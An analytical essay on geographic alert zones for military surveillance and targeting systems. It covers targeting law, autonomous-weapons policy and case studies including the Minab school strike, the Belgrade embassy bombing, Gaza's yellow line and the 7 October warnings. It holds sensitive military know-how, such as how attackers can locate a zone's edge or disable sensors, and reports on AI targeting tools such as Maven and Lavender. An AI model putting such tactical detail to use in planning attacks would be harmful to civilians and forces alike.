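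No-strike lists, by contrast, record places that need protection. A site's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target, because the list contains only what somebody knew about and entered. The school in Minab, Iran, that an American missile struck in 2026 was beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A zone around that base with a modest margin for error could easily have included the school.

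Some of the doctrine may have changed, because the Pentagon revised its rules for choosing targets in April 2026, according to the same report. It did not release the revision, and the newest public edition is from 2018. The revision adds material on reducing civilian harm and envisages future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI did begin to initiate actions, a zone that now only determines who is alerted to a truck could become part of the permission to attack it.

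### Geographic limits on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also limits the area of engagements. It requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

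The directive sets no maximum size or duration for the area and does not require anyone to map it. The limit is whatever the commander and operator intended, so it is only as precise as the orders they give. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a surveillance system that only sends alerts.

Weapons policy requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or request input from a person. Under the strict combined rule, however, an alert system that detects a launcher outside the zone alerts nobody. Designers who adopt the boundary from weapons policy should also require the system to consult the operator when it detects something outside the zone.

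The January 2023 version may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The memorandum contains nothing about geographic limits. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for revising the existing definitions instead of replacing them. No successor is publicly known, although the department could have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

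Members of Congress have taken an interest in the rewrite. In a June 2026 letter, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it balances rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate such weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians. He also asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces. The House version of the annual defence bill instructs the Pentagon to update the directive. The Senate version is more specific, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it is uncertain whether the draft rules will pass Congress.

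The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty with stricter limits. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example by confining them to places without civilians. Several of these limits match fields in the zone record, but their purpose is different. A weapon's user may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and a limit on area at least bounds that uncertainty.

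States have not yet accepted such limits as binding. A review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

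About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. The majority could not decide the outcome because the convention's 128 parties work by consensus.

Even a binding treaty would probably not govern the combined rule. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes, in a footnote, the definition that the expert group agreed earlier in the year, which covers systems that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator intervening. A system that only alerts a commander does not attack anything. Lundgren and Wood think the definition is too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

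### What the law asks about someone inside the zone

Presence in a zone does not make a person or object a lawful target. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilian. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Under Article 52, an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is presumed not to be making an effective contribution to military action if there is doubt.

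Under Article 50, the presence of fighters among a civilian population also does not deprive that population of its civilian character. A commander who draws a zone around a village because rocket crews use it therefore has a reason to watch the village, but the people who live there remain protected.

The United States has not ratified the protocol. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which would bind countries outside the treaty. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

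Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage of using an AI system. For the truck, someone must first decide that rocket crews attacking the base are a class of lawful targets. Someone must then choose which features identify a crew and check the truck for them. Finally, any attacker must make sure that the truck they are aiming at is the one the sensors detected. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade failed at this last stage because the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building.

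A zone can affect these stages without anyone noticing. If staff start to treat being on the road as a feature of a rocket crew, location becomes part of the classification, and every farmer who drives there has that feature. The effect of location can be large. When two independent sensors agree on a launcher, the chance of a real threat is 93% inside the zone and 15% outside it. The detections are identical, so the entire difference comes from what was known about other vehicles in each place.

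It is reasonable to use that difference to decide which alert to open first. Using it to justify a strike is much harder, because the law requires a judgement about this particular truck, and a commander who sees only "93%" can't tell how much of the figure comes from the truck itself. Human Rights Watch objects more generally to militaries substituting statistical inference for the judgements that the law requires. It would help if legal officers asked, as the article on The Cove proposes, whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on the verification that the staff hold, "independent of the AI". They could also ask whether it would still be distinguishable if the same truck were a kilometre outside the zone.

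A system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza shows how directly a location alert can lead to an attack. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that software called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people already on a target list and alerted operators when they reached their homes, and that an attack would follow. Reportedly, another system, Lavender, had proposed the names by rating most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100, and a human then checked only that the person was male. Wolf uses the report as an illustration without assuming it is accurate. Israel's military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and rejected the magazine's figures as baseless.

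If the report is right, the alert was triggered when a person on the operators' list arrived at his family home. His arrival would have helped operators find him, but it would have added no evidence that he belonged on the list, and it would have made harm to his family more likely.

The protocol requires only as much verification as is feasible. Wolf explains that lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs. On the military side, checks slow operations, and higher standards of accuracy let more real targets escape. A base under rocket attack can do less checking than one planning a raid for next week. But Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot choose a fast AI system and then use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipped precautions. The same argument would apply to a commander who approved a zone in order to shorten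 the later checks.

### Deciding before the event

The best argument for zones is that they let staff do some of the thinking when they have time to do it properly. In the days before a zone comes into force, staff can consult a lawyer, find the schools, ask the police which farmers use the road at night and argue about the boundary. Once a rocket crew is in place, staff may have only a minute or two. Wolf's account of feasibility supports this, because a check that would be impracticable during an attack may be easy the week before.

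A zone also limits the damage from faulty software. If an update makes the model label every trailer a launcher, the commander receives false alarms from only one stretch of road rather than the whole province. The record names the person who approved the zone, so an investigator knows whom to ask about the boundary.

However, the commander who signs on 1 March approves a description of a place, and the place can change before the approval expires. A family may move into an empty farmhouse, or a market may reopen. If the zone is for a weapon, people may treat the old approval as a judgement about who is there now. A bad approval does less harm inside a zone for alerts, because somebody still looks before anything happens. Outside the boundary, though, a strict rule blocks an alert from two working sensors on the night of 9 March because of a decision made on 1 March, so nobody looks.

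The zone can keep most of its benefits without that power. In the example, being inside the zone multiplies the odds of a real threat by 16, while being outside multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about a fifth. A strict zone test treats that fifth as zero. Software that used the actual ratio would rank alerts from outside lower, but an unusually clear image of a launcher a kilometre outside the zone could still reach the commander. The rule would be less predictable, since nobody could tell from the map alone which alerts would reach the commander.

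Directive 3000.09 partly addresses the problem of outdated approval. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons again if the intended environment, the set of targets or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. A zone record could list similar triggers next to its expiry date. If the market reopened or the attackers switched from trucks to motorcycles, the base commander would then have to review the boundary without waiting for the zone to expire on 15 March.

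## How a zone comes to be wrong

A reopened market triggers a review only if somebody notices it and tells whoever keeps the zone record. Otherwise, the software keeps using a boundary that no longer suits the place, and the alerts that pass may look normal. Zones go wrong in at least five ways, and different people can notice each one.

| Error | Example near the base | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
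| Stale information | A family moved into the "empty" farmhouse in January | A patrol, or an analyst with a recent image |
| Wrong coordinates or map reference | A clerk mistypes one digit of a corner | Someone who plots the loaded zone on a separate map |
| Boundary too wide or too narrow | The zone ends 200 m short of the field that rocket crews use | Someone who knows the ground and the attackers' habits |
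| Map and ground differ | Soldiers set the marker posts along a ditch, 150 m from the mapped line | Someone who walks the line with a GPS receiver |
| Zone outlives its purpose | The crews switch to another road, and staff keep renewing the old zone | Someone who asks what the zone is still for |

A zone can be wrong because the information behind it is out of date, even if its boundary is exactly where the commander wanted it. Checking the coordinates won't reveal the error. If the coordinates were mistyped, a new photograph of the intended place will look fine because the zone was drawn somewhere else.

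### A boundary in the wrong place

Large coordinate errors are easier to catch than small ones. Someone who reads 33°30′ as 33.30 degrees moves a corner about 22 km, and the zone lands in another district. A single wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude moves the corner about 111 metres to a kilometre, so the zone may still look plausible on a map. A mix-up between two map reference systems is harder to spot because it shifts every corner by nearly the same amount and the zone keeps its shape.

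If a square zone 2 km on a side is placed 300 metres too far east, it loses a strip 300 metres wide and 2 km long on its western side. That is 0.6 of the 4 square kilometres the commander approved, or 15%. The zone also gains an equal strip on its eastern side that no one approved. Its area hasn't changed, so a check on its size would not detect the error.

If the zone also moves 300 metres north, the overlap shrinks to 1.7 km by 1.7 km, and the zone no longer covers 28% of the approved ground. The same mistake removes a larger share of a smaller zone. For example, a 1 km square loses 30% from the sideways shift alone.

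These percentages measure ground area, and the share of threats missed can be very different. If the road runs north to south 200 metres inside the western edge, it lies entirely within the 15% strip, and the shifted zone would block every alert about a truck on it.

Drawing the boundary too wide or too tight also changes the area more than people might guess. Moving every side of the 2 km square out by 300 metres increases its area by 69%, from 4 to 6.76 square kilometres. Moving every side in by 300 metres leaves 1.96 square kilometres, less than half the original area. The coordinates in this case match what the commander signed, so only a judgement about the threat can show that they are wrong.

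### Objects near the edge

Even when a zone's boundary is correct, sensor error can put nearby objects on the wrong side of it. Suppose a truck is 50 metres outside a long, straight edge, and sensors' position errors across that edge have a standard deviation of 50 metres. A single sensor will place the truck inside the zone whenever its error exceeds one standard deviation towards the zone, which happens about 16% of the time.

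If the rule requires both the camera and the radar to place the truck inside the zone, and their position errors are independent, the chance is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.5%. But the two sensors may share a source of error, such as a misaligned map that both use to convert measurements into coordinates. If all the error comes from that map, both sensors misplace the truck by the same amount in the same direction, and the chance stays at 16%. If half the variance in each sensor's error comes from the map, the chance is about 6%.

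Requiring both sensors to place an object inside the zone also blocks more alerts about trucks that really are inside it. A less strict alternative is to average the two positions before applying the zone test.

| How the software uses the positions | Truck 50 m outside passes | Truck 50 m inside passes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 16% | 84% |
| Both must place it inside, independent errors | 2.5% | 71% |
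| Both must place it inside, fully shared error | 16% | 84% |
| Average of the two, independent errors | 8% | 92% |

The average looks like the better choice for an alert, because it passes 92% of the trucks actually inside the zone and halves the number of trucks outside it that are wrongly passed.

When the zone itself is wrong, adding sensors only makes the software apply the wrong boundary more reliably. If the loaded boundary is 100 metres too far out, the truck that was 50 metres outside the approved edge is now 50 metres inside the loaded one. One sensor places it inside the loaded boundary 84% of the time. The average of two independent sensors does so 92% of the time, and the average of ten does so 99.9% of the time.

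This happens because a sensor measures where the truck is, not where the commander meant to draw the boundary or whether the reasons for drawing it there still hold. An analyst might see from the logs that launchers keep appearing just beyond the edge, but would need to know something about the zone's purpose to recognise that as a fault in the boundary.

### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent example of a stale location record is the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran. The strike was planned against a fixed site, and no surveillance alert is known to have triggered it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners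 choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The case is therefore evidence about how militaries keep records of places, but it doesn't test the combined alert rule.

Most of the detail comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon investigation. The fullest version is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. Several other accounts repeat the same material.

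The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and accounts differ slightly on when it was separated. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, dates the new wall to between 2013 and 2016. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which follows The New York Times, dates both a barrier and a separate entrance to 2016. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. Albergotti reports that Reuters also found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

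In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the main military database from which staff develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, The Decoder reports. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody changed the entry that classified it as a military facility.

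The imagery was also old. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If that is right, the picture was taken after the wall, the entrance and the play markings had appeared, so it should already have shown signs of a school. Its age would then be only part of the explanation. Albergotti's sources suggest that reviewers might still have missed these signs because, without comparing newer images with older ones, someone who believed the record had little reason to doubt it.

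The site then went through the usual stages of review, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express's account of the investigation. The reviewers had little time, since American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An optional process called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone started it.

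No one from the US military's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The Biden administration had built up these teams after the Kabul drone strike of 2021, and their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials cited by Bloomberg blamed the lack of review on both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning, but it's uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts.

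#### The dispute over AI

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They thought AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, gave a similar view in Military Times, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

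The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg in September gave AI a larger role, saying some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

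The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong classification was years old when Maven received it, so the software did not create the error. But Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes, and people who think the software checks a record's age have less reason to check it themselves. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies, so such a check seems to have been technically possible before the strike.

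#### The death toll and the unreleased report

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran also gives more than 150, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, citing the Fars news agency, also gives 168 dead, about 120 of them pupils. ARY News reports 182 dead, made up of 168 students and 14 teachers, but it may have mistaken the total of 168 for the number of students.

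In September, the UN mission concluded that it had reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

The Pentagon's own report had apparently still not come out by early December. Work on it began in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been all but complete for months. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of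 completing it, but the 30 days don't begin while the investigation remains officially open.

Until the report appears, the account of the 2019 note and the staff's reliance on Maven depends on people outsiders can't question. The evidence for the wall and the playground is stronger because anyone can look at the commercial images.

#### What the same error would do to an alert zone

A zone drawn from the old compound's perimeter would have included the school. Each morning, a camera and a radar could both have detected a crowd arriving at a site recorded as a military facility. Both sensors would have been right about the crowd, and its location would have been inside the zone. If the permitted types included groups of people, the alert would have passed every test and gone to the commander.

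The zone record described earlier has a field for the date of its latest evidence. The Minab case suggests that it also needs the date when somebody last checked what the site was used for. A hurried reviewer might have thought an image from 2019 was recent enough, but the judgement attached to it probably predated the wall. The Decoder reports one proposal for prompting this check automatically, by comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would have a good chance of identifying a school with a website, but less chance of identifying a family in a farmhouse.

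### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The record for Minab gave the correct location but described the site incorrectly. In Belgrade, planners started with the wrong coordinates and did not notice the error because their records were outdated.

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 yards away. The headquarters was the only target the CIA nominated in the 11-week campaign (Zakaria, 1999). An intelligence officer had worked out its position with land-navigation techniques, which the CIA's director, George Tenet, said should not be used to aim weapons from the air.

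The next step should have been to find out what stood at those coordinates. The principal map was from 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Transcript* of a briefing three days after the attack. It showed an unidentified building at the target and placed the embassy at its former site in the old part of the city. The embassy had moved in 1996, so checking only the map's date would not have revealed the error.

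The officials said other information sources had also failed to place the embassy correctly. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), Tenet, the director, described "a series of errors" and accepted responsibility for the part intelligence had played. He acknowledged that the CIA had no procedural guidelines for officers who chose targets. The database checks found neither the directorate's true location nor the embassy's.

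Checking several databases has the same weakness as circular reporting if their entries were copied from one source. The public accounts don't establish how these databases were related, but they show that the databases' agreement was not evidence that the coordinates were safe.

The lookups were also limited to checking whether any known protected site stood at the coordinates. To confirm that the directorate was there, planners would have needed separate evidence, such as a report from someone who knew the building by sight.

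The explanation comes from the government that carried out the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reported that Tenet told Congress nobody had knowingly targeted the embassy. Beijing rejected Washington's apology, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* found the CIA's account odd enough to make that rejection understandable.

An error of 300 yards (about 274 metres) was enough to put a bomb on the wrong building. A sideways shift of that size would move the 2 km alert zone off only 14% of its approved ground. Location errors therefore affect zones less than aim points, but for the same reason a misplaced zone can go on producing reasonable alerts for weeks before anybody checks its coordinates.

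### Gaza's "yellow line"

A boundary on a map can guide people's behaviour on the ground only if they can see it there. In October 2025, under a ceasefire with Hamas, Israeli troops withdrew to a line that official maps marked in yellow. The defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered troops to mark it with yellow concrete blocks and warned that anyone crossing it would be "met with fire". The line governs where people may go and when soldiers may shoot, so it is another analogy for an alert zone.

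BBC's *New images show Israeli control line deeper into Gaza than expected* reports that the White House, President Trump and the Israeli military each published a different map of the line before the ceasefire. The military put another version online on 14 October. Journalists compared that map and later ones with satellite images and drone footage, and found many markers well inside the territory on the Palestinian side.

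| When and where | Distance beyond the mapped line | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, near al-Atatra | Blocks up to 520 m | BBC |
| October 2025, near Khan Younis | Blocks 180–290 m | BBC |
| December 2025, Khan Younis | Two blocks, about 220 m and 390 m | Reuters |
| July 2026, near Khan Younis | Earth barrier about 400 m | Haaretz |
| July 2026, Rafah area | Earth barrier up to 1,300 m | Haaretz |

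The Reuters measurements appeared in Cyprus Mail's *How Israel moved its ‘Yellow Line’ deeper into a shattered Gaza City* (2026), and L'Orient Today summarised those from Haaretz. Arab News' *Israel operating beyond ceasefire line in Gaza, satellite images suggest* (2026) describes a wider BBC survey in January, which found that Israeli personnel had moved 16 markers in three areas an average of 295 metres from their original positions. More than half of another 205 markers were also deeper inside Gaza than the agreement specified. Nearly 10 km of the line had no markers at all.

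Israel's military disputes the conclusion. It first told the BBC only that it was marking the line to create "tactical clarity". After the Reuters investigation, it denied shifting the line and said it placed markers according to the terrain and operational needs. A military source added that buildings and other obstacles often made it impossible to follow the map exactly, and described the published maps as "illustrations".

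Terrain could explain why a block sits on the nearest road instead of in the ruins of a house. Some analysts told the BBC that certain blocks seemed to be where people would see them, while others thought Israel was creating a buffer in front of its troops. Terrain is a weaker explanation for al-Tuffah, a neighbourhood of Gaza City, where Reuters found that the military put blocks beyond the mapped line, moved them roughly 200 metres further in and then destroyed at least 40 buildings. The military issued a denial without providing evidence and declined to say why it had moved those blocks.

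The gap between the mapped line and the markers on the ground most affects the people inside it. On 19 December, an air strike hit a school building in al-Tuffah and killed five people, according to local authorities. The building was 330 metres on the Palestinian side of the mapped line but close to a marker that Israeli forces had moved. A resident who had studied the map could have thought the building was well outside the zone, while a soldier who went by the markers might have thought it was at the edge.

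An alert system would face the same disagreement. If its software used the published map and the soldiers used the blocks, a person between the two lines would be inside the zone by one and outside it by the other. Two accurate sensors would confirm only the person's position, not which line applied. Staff would first have to decide which line has authority. If it is the blocks, they need to survey each one, load its coordinates and issue a new version whenever a block moves. If the maps are only illustrations, the software has no approved boundary to load. Until staff decide, an alert from the disputed strip should include the distance to both lines, so that the commander can see that the boundary is uncertain.

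Old copies of a map cause a related problem. In mid-March 2026, the military sent aid groups maps with a second, "orange" line marking an additional restricted area that covers about 11% of Gaza. The Times of Israel's *New maps provided to aid groups show expanded zone of IDF control* reports that the military did not release these maps publicly or mark the new line on the ground. COGAT, the Israeli defence body that controls access to Gaza, said aid groups had to coordinate their movements in the area and that it updated the boundary as the situation changed. It would not say how often it sent out new maps, or whether it had told civilians where the line was. Two aid workers said the yellow line had also moved forward on the March map, to include what had been the restricted area. If so, anyone still using the earlier map had both lines in the wrong place.

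### When nobody ends a zone

The ceasefire agreement treated the yellow line as temporary, pending a fuller Israeli withdrawal. By July 2026 that withdrawal had stalled and Israel had built more than 14 miles of earth barrier in the area of the line, according to *Israel is building a miles-long earthen barrier inside Gaza, entrenching its division* (Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The military said the barrier would prevent infiltration and protect its troops and nearby Israeli communities. It also said it was working to mark the line clearly to prevent harm to people not involved in the fighting. Later that month, residents and Hamas officials said Israel had moved the markers forward again, according to *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

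Whatever Israel intends, a line that negotiators drew for a staged withdrawal now supports a longer-term defence. An alert zone's purpose can also change, even without a political dispute. For example, a commander might approve a zone to catch rocket crews. The crews leave, and other staff come to rely on the zone's cameras to watch for smugglers. They renew the zone every two weeks, although the evidence for its boundary concerned the rocket crews.

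In the earlier example with two independent sensors, the zone held 80% of the threats, and the commander received 65 true alerts and 5 false ones a month. If the attackers move so that only 20% of threats fall inside the zone, the commander receives about 16 true alerts and still 5 false ones. The rule then misses 84 threats out of 100, up from 35.

The alerts give little sign of this. About 76% of them are still real, down from 93%, and most commanders would consider 76% excellent. The total has dropped from 70 a month to 21, so a staff that sees only escalated alerts could easily conclude that the attacks are dying down.

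An expiry date should prevent this, but only if renewing a zone requires more than a signature. The rules could require an officer who asks for another two weeks to produce evidence gathered since the last approval and name the threat it concerns. Analysts looked at the building in Minab several times, but none of those reviews changed its recorded classification.

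## Alerts held back and alerts trusted too much

A commander can see false alarms on the screen but not the alerts the rule withholds, so the rule's misses are much harder to notice.

### What a strict rule holds back

Near the base, a strict version of the rule withholds a real alert if only one sensor can detect the threat or if the threat is outside the zone. It also withholds the alert while the system looks for a second sensor or while one of the sensors is broken. In the earlier example with two independent sensors and a zone, the rule missed 35 threats in 100, and 34 of those had registered on at least one sensor. That example assumed both sensors always worked and a second look took no time.

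Under a strict two-sensor rule, no alert can pass while either sensor is down. If each sensor is out of order 5% of the time, independently of the other, at least one is down 9.75% of the time, or about 70 hours in a 30-day month. A system that relied on one sensor would be without a working sensor for only 36 hours.

A second look also takes time. Suppose a steerable camera needs a minute to turn, focus and classify what it finds. That may be too long if a rocket crew has already parked. Detections can also queue. In the bad weather described earlier, the two sensors produce about one unconfirmed detection every ten seconds, so the queue grows by about five detections a minute. If the software applies the zone test first, only one detection in 20 needs a second look, or about one every three and a half minutes, and the camera can keep up.

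A wrongly withheld alert leaves at most a line in a log that nobody has a reason to read. The threat may leave no trace either, for instance if a crew scouts a firing position and then drives away. People woken by false alarms complain, so the staff who adjust the system hear mostly about those, and their natural response is to make the tests stricter.

An attacker can defeat the easier of the two sensors. They can also find where the zone ends by sending a harmless truck carrying a length of pipe down the road on several nights and noting where the patrols stop reacting.

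### The night before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups attacked Israel from Gaza, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. No account suggests that Israel used a combined two-sensor and zone rule, so the attack is only an analogy. It shows how staff can dismiss signals one at a time and how attackers can disable sensors.

Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) summarises the inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic intelligence agency. Between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, 45 Israeli SIM cards became active on Hamas phones in Gaza. At 3:03 a.m. the agency warned the other security branches that this and other signs could indicate an offensive. But its staff discounted the SIM cards because a similar number had become active at the same time the year before.

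*'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024), a press investigation based on interviews with officers, describes another check that seemed reassuring. Israeli intelligence had built a model to warn of a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force. The model's key indicator was the disappearance of the fighters' phone signals, because analysts expected them to approach the border through tunnels. Officers asked whether the phones had vanished and were correctly told that the phones had not. Most of the fighters did not yet know about the attack, and when the order came at about 4 a.m. they went above ground.

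The phone check worked like a second sensor that could detect only one kind of attack. A strict rule would have treated a negative result as a reason to block the alert. A revised military inquiry offers some support for Ilnai's account. According to Israel National News, citing a Channel 12 report, the inquiry found that the chief of staff had concentrated on tunnels that night. His first question to the division commander after the attack began was about a tunnel, though Hamas had used none.

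The Shin Bet said a similar number of SIM cards had been switched on a year earlier, while Ilnai reports that far more were switched on than before, across a wider area. The cards alone were weak evidence if the Shin Bet is right, but Ilnai's account would mean that staff treated an unusual event as routine.

The cards were only one of at least five warning signs that night, which included suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports the army's finding that officials had a plausible explanation for each, usually that it had happened before. Suppose each sign is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night, and the signs arise independently. Five of them would multiply the odds of an attack by 32, turning odds of 1 to 1,000 into a chance of about 3%. That is too low to justify a war but probably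 high enough to wake a garrison. A similar calculation made an innocent driver in Kabul look dangerous, and this one is sound only if the signs really are more common before attacks. Reassuring signs that night, such as an unusually quiet border, would lower the figure.

Few people could combine the signs. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the air force passed its own observations of irregular activity to military intelligence, which did not tell the air force about the SIM cards. Commanders also withheld the warnings from soldiers at the border to protect the sources. Of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, 157 died in the fighting. The inquiry concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had had all the information.

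That conclusion needs some caution, because a committee of experts later rated the military's inquiry into the night before the attack "red", meaning unfit for learning, according to Ynetnews. The committee nevertheless reached a similar view. It found that the army had gathered high-quality information which, with professional analysis, could have prompted an alert, Israel National News reports. The army's own estimate was more modest. It thought a better assessment would have led to a higher alert for a local attack but not for an all-out war, according to Wolf and Friling (2025), in *7 key takeaways from the Israeli military's report*.

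Senior commanders did receive some of the signals that night, held several calls about them and decided against raising the alert, so filters were not solely to blame. An earlier alert may have influenced them. Ilnai reports that earlier in 2023 the same division commander had deployed commandos, helicopters and drones after a warning, and no attack came. Such an alert looks false afterwards, even if the deployment deterred an attack.

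#### When the sensors went dark

At about 6:20 a.m., Hamas began firing rockets, and small drones dropped explosives on the observation and communication towers along the border. The explosives disabled sensors and remotely operated machine guns in some towers, while snipers shot at cameras, according to Page (2025) in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*. Page estimates from footage that the attackers used more than 100 small drones. The Israeli military counted 57, according to JNS.

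An inquiry into surveillance on the border found that only three of the area's five observation balloons were working before the attack, Israel National News reports. It also found that the lookouts had reported unusual movements beforehand, but the division had not interpreted them as preparations for an attack.

Under a strict two-sensor rule, each broken camera would have reduced the number of alerts just as the number of attackers rose. A well-designed system would treat camera failures as a detection. Suppose a border has 20 cameras and each fails by chance once in 100 days. After one failure, the chance that any of the other 19 will fail within ten minutes is about 1 in 760. A power cut could also explain two failures, but someone should find out the cause immediately.

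The attackers also crossed the border in more places than planners had expected. The military counted 114 breaches in the fence. DW reports that planners had expected an invasion through up to eight border points, while Hamas had more than 60 routes. Ynetnews reports that Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers from two locations. The two planning estimates may come from different plans, but either would have been a poor basis for a pre-authorised zone.

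### A crossing that several sensors recorded

On 1 January 2022, a man climbed the fences on the South Korean side of the Demilitarized Zone and walked into North Korea. A fence alarm went off, and three cameras recorded him a total of five times. Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* reports the findings of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff.

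| Time | What the equipment registered | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12:51 | A camera showed him near the restricted border area | Broadcast a warning and took no further action |
| 18:36 | The fence alarm sounded and cameras recorded him crossing | Sent a team, found no trace and closed the case |
| 21:17 | A thermal device detected him inside the zone | Began an operation, but thought he was coming south |
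| 22:49 | Staff confirmed that he was north of the border | Too late to stop him |

Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea* puts the fence crossing at 12:51, but the evening time fits the rest of the sequence better.

The 18:36 alert effectively met both tests, since two kinds of sensor had recorded the same event in one of the most closely guarded zones in the world. The soldiers watching the screens missed the man because the picture was blurred, then replayed the footage from the wrong moment. Yang reports that the recording server's clock was about four minutes out because staff had not synchronised it twice a day as the guidelines required. Software that matched the sensors' records within a one-minute window would have failed for the same reason.

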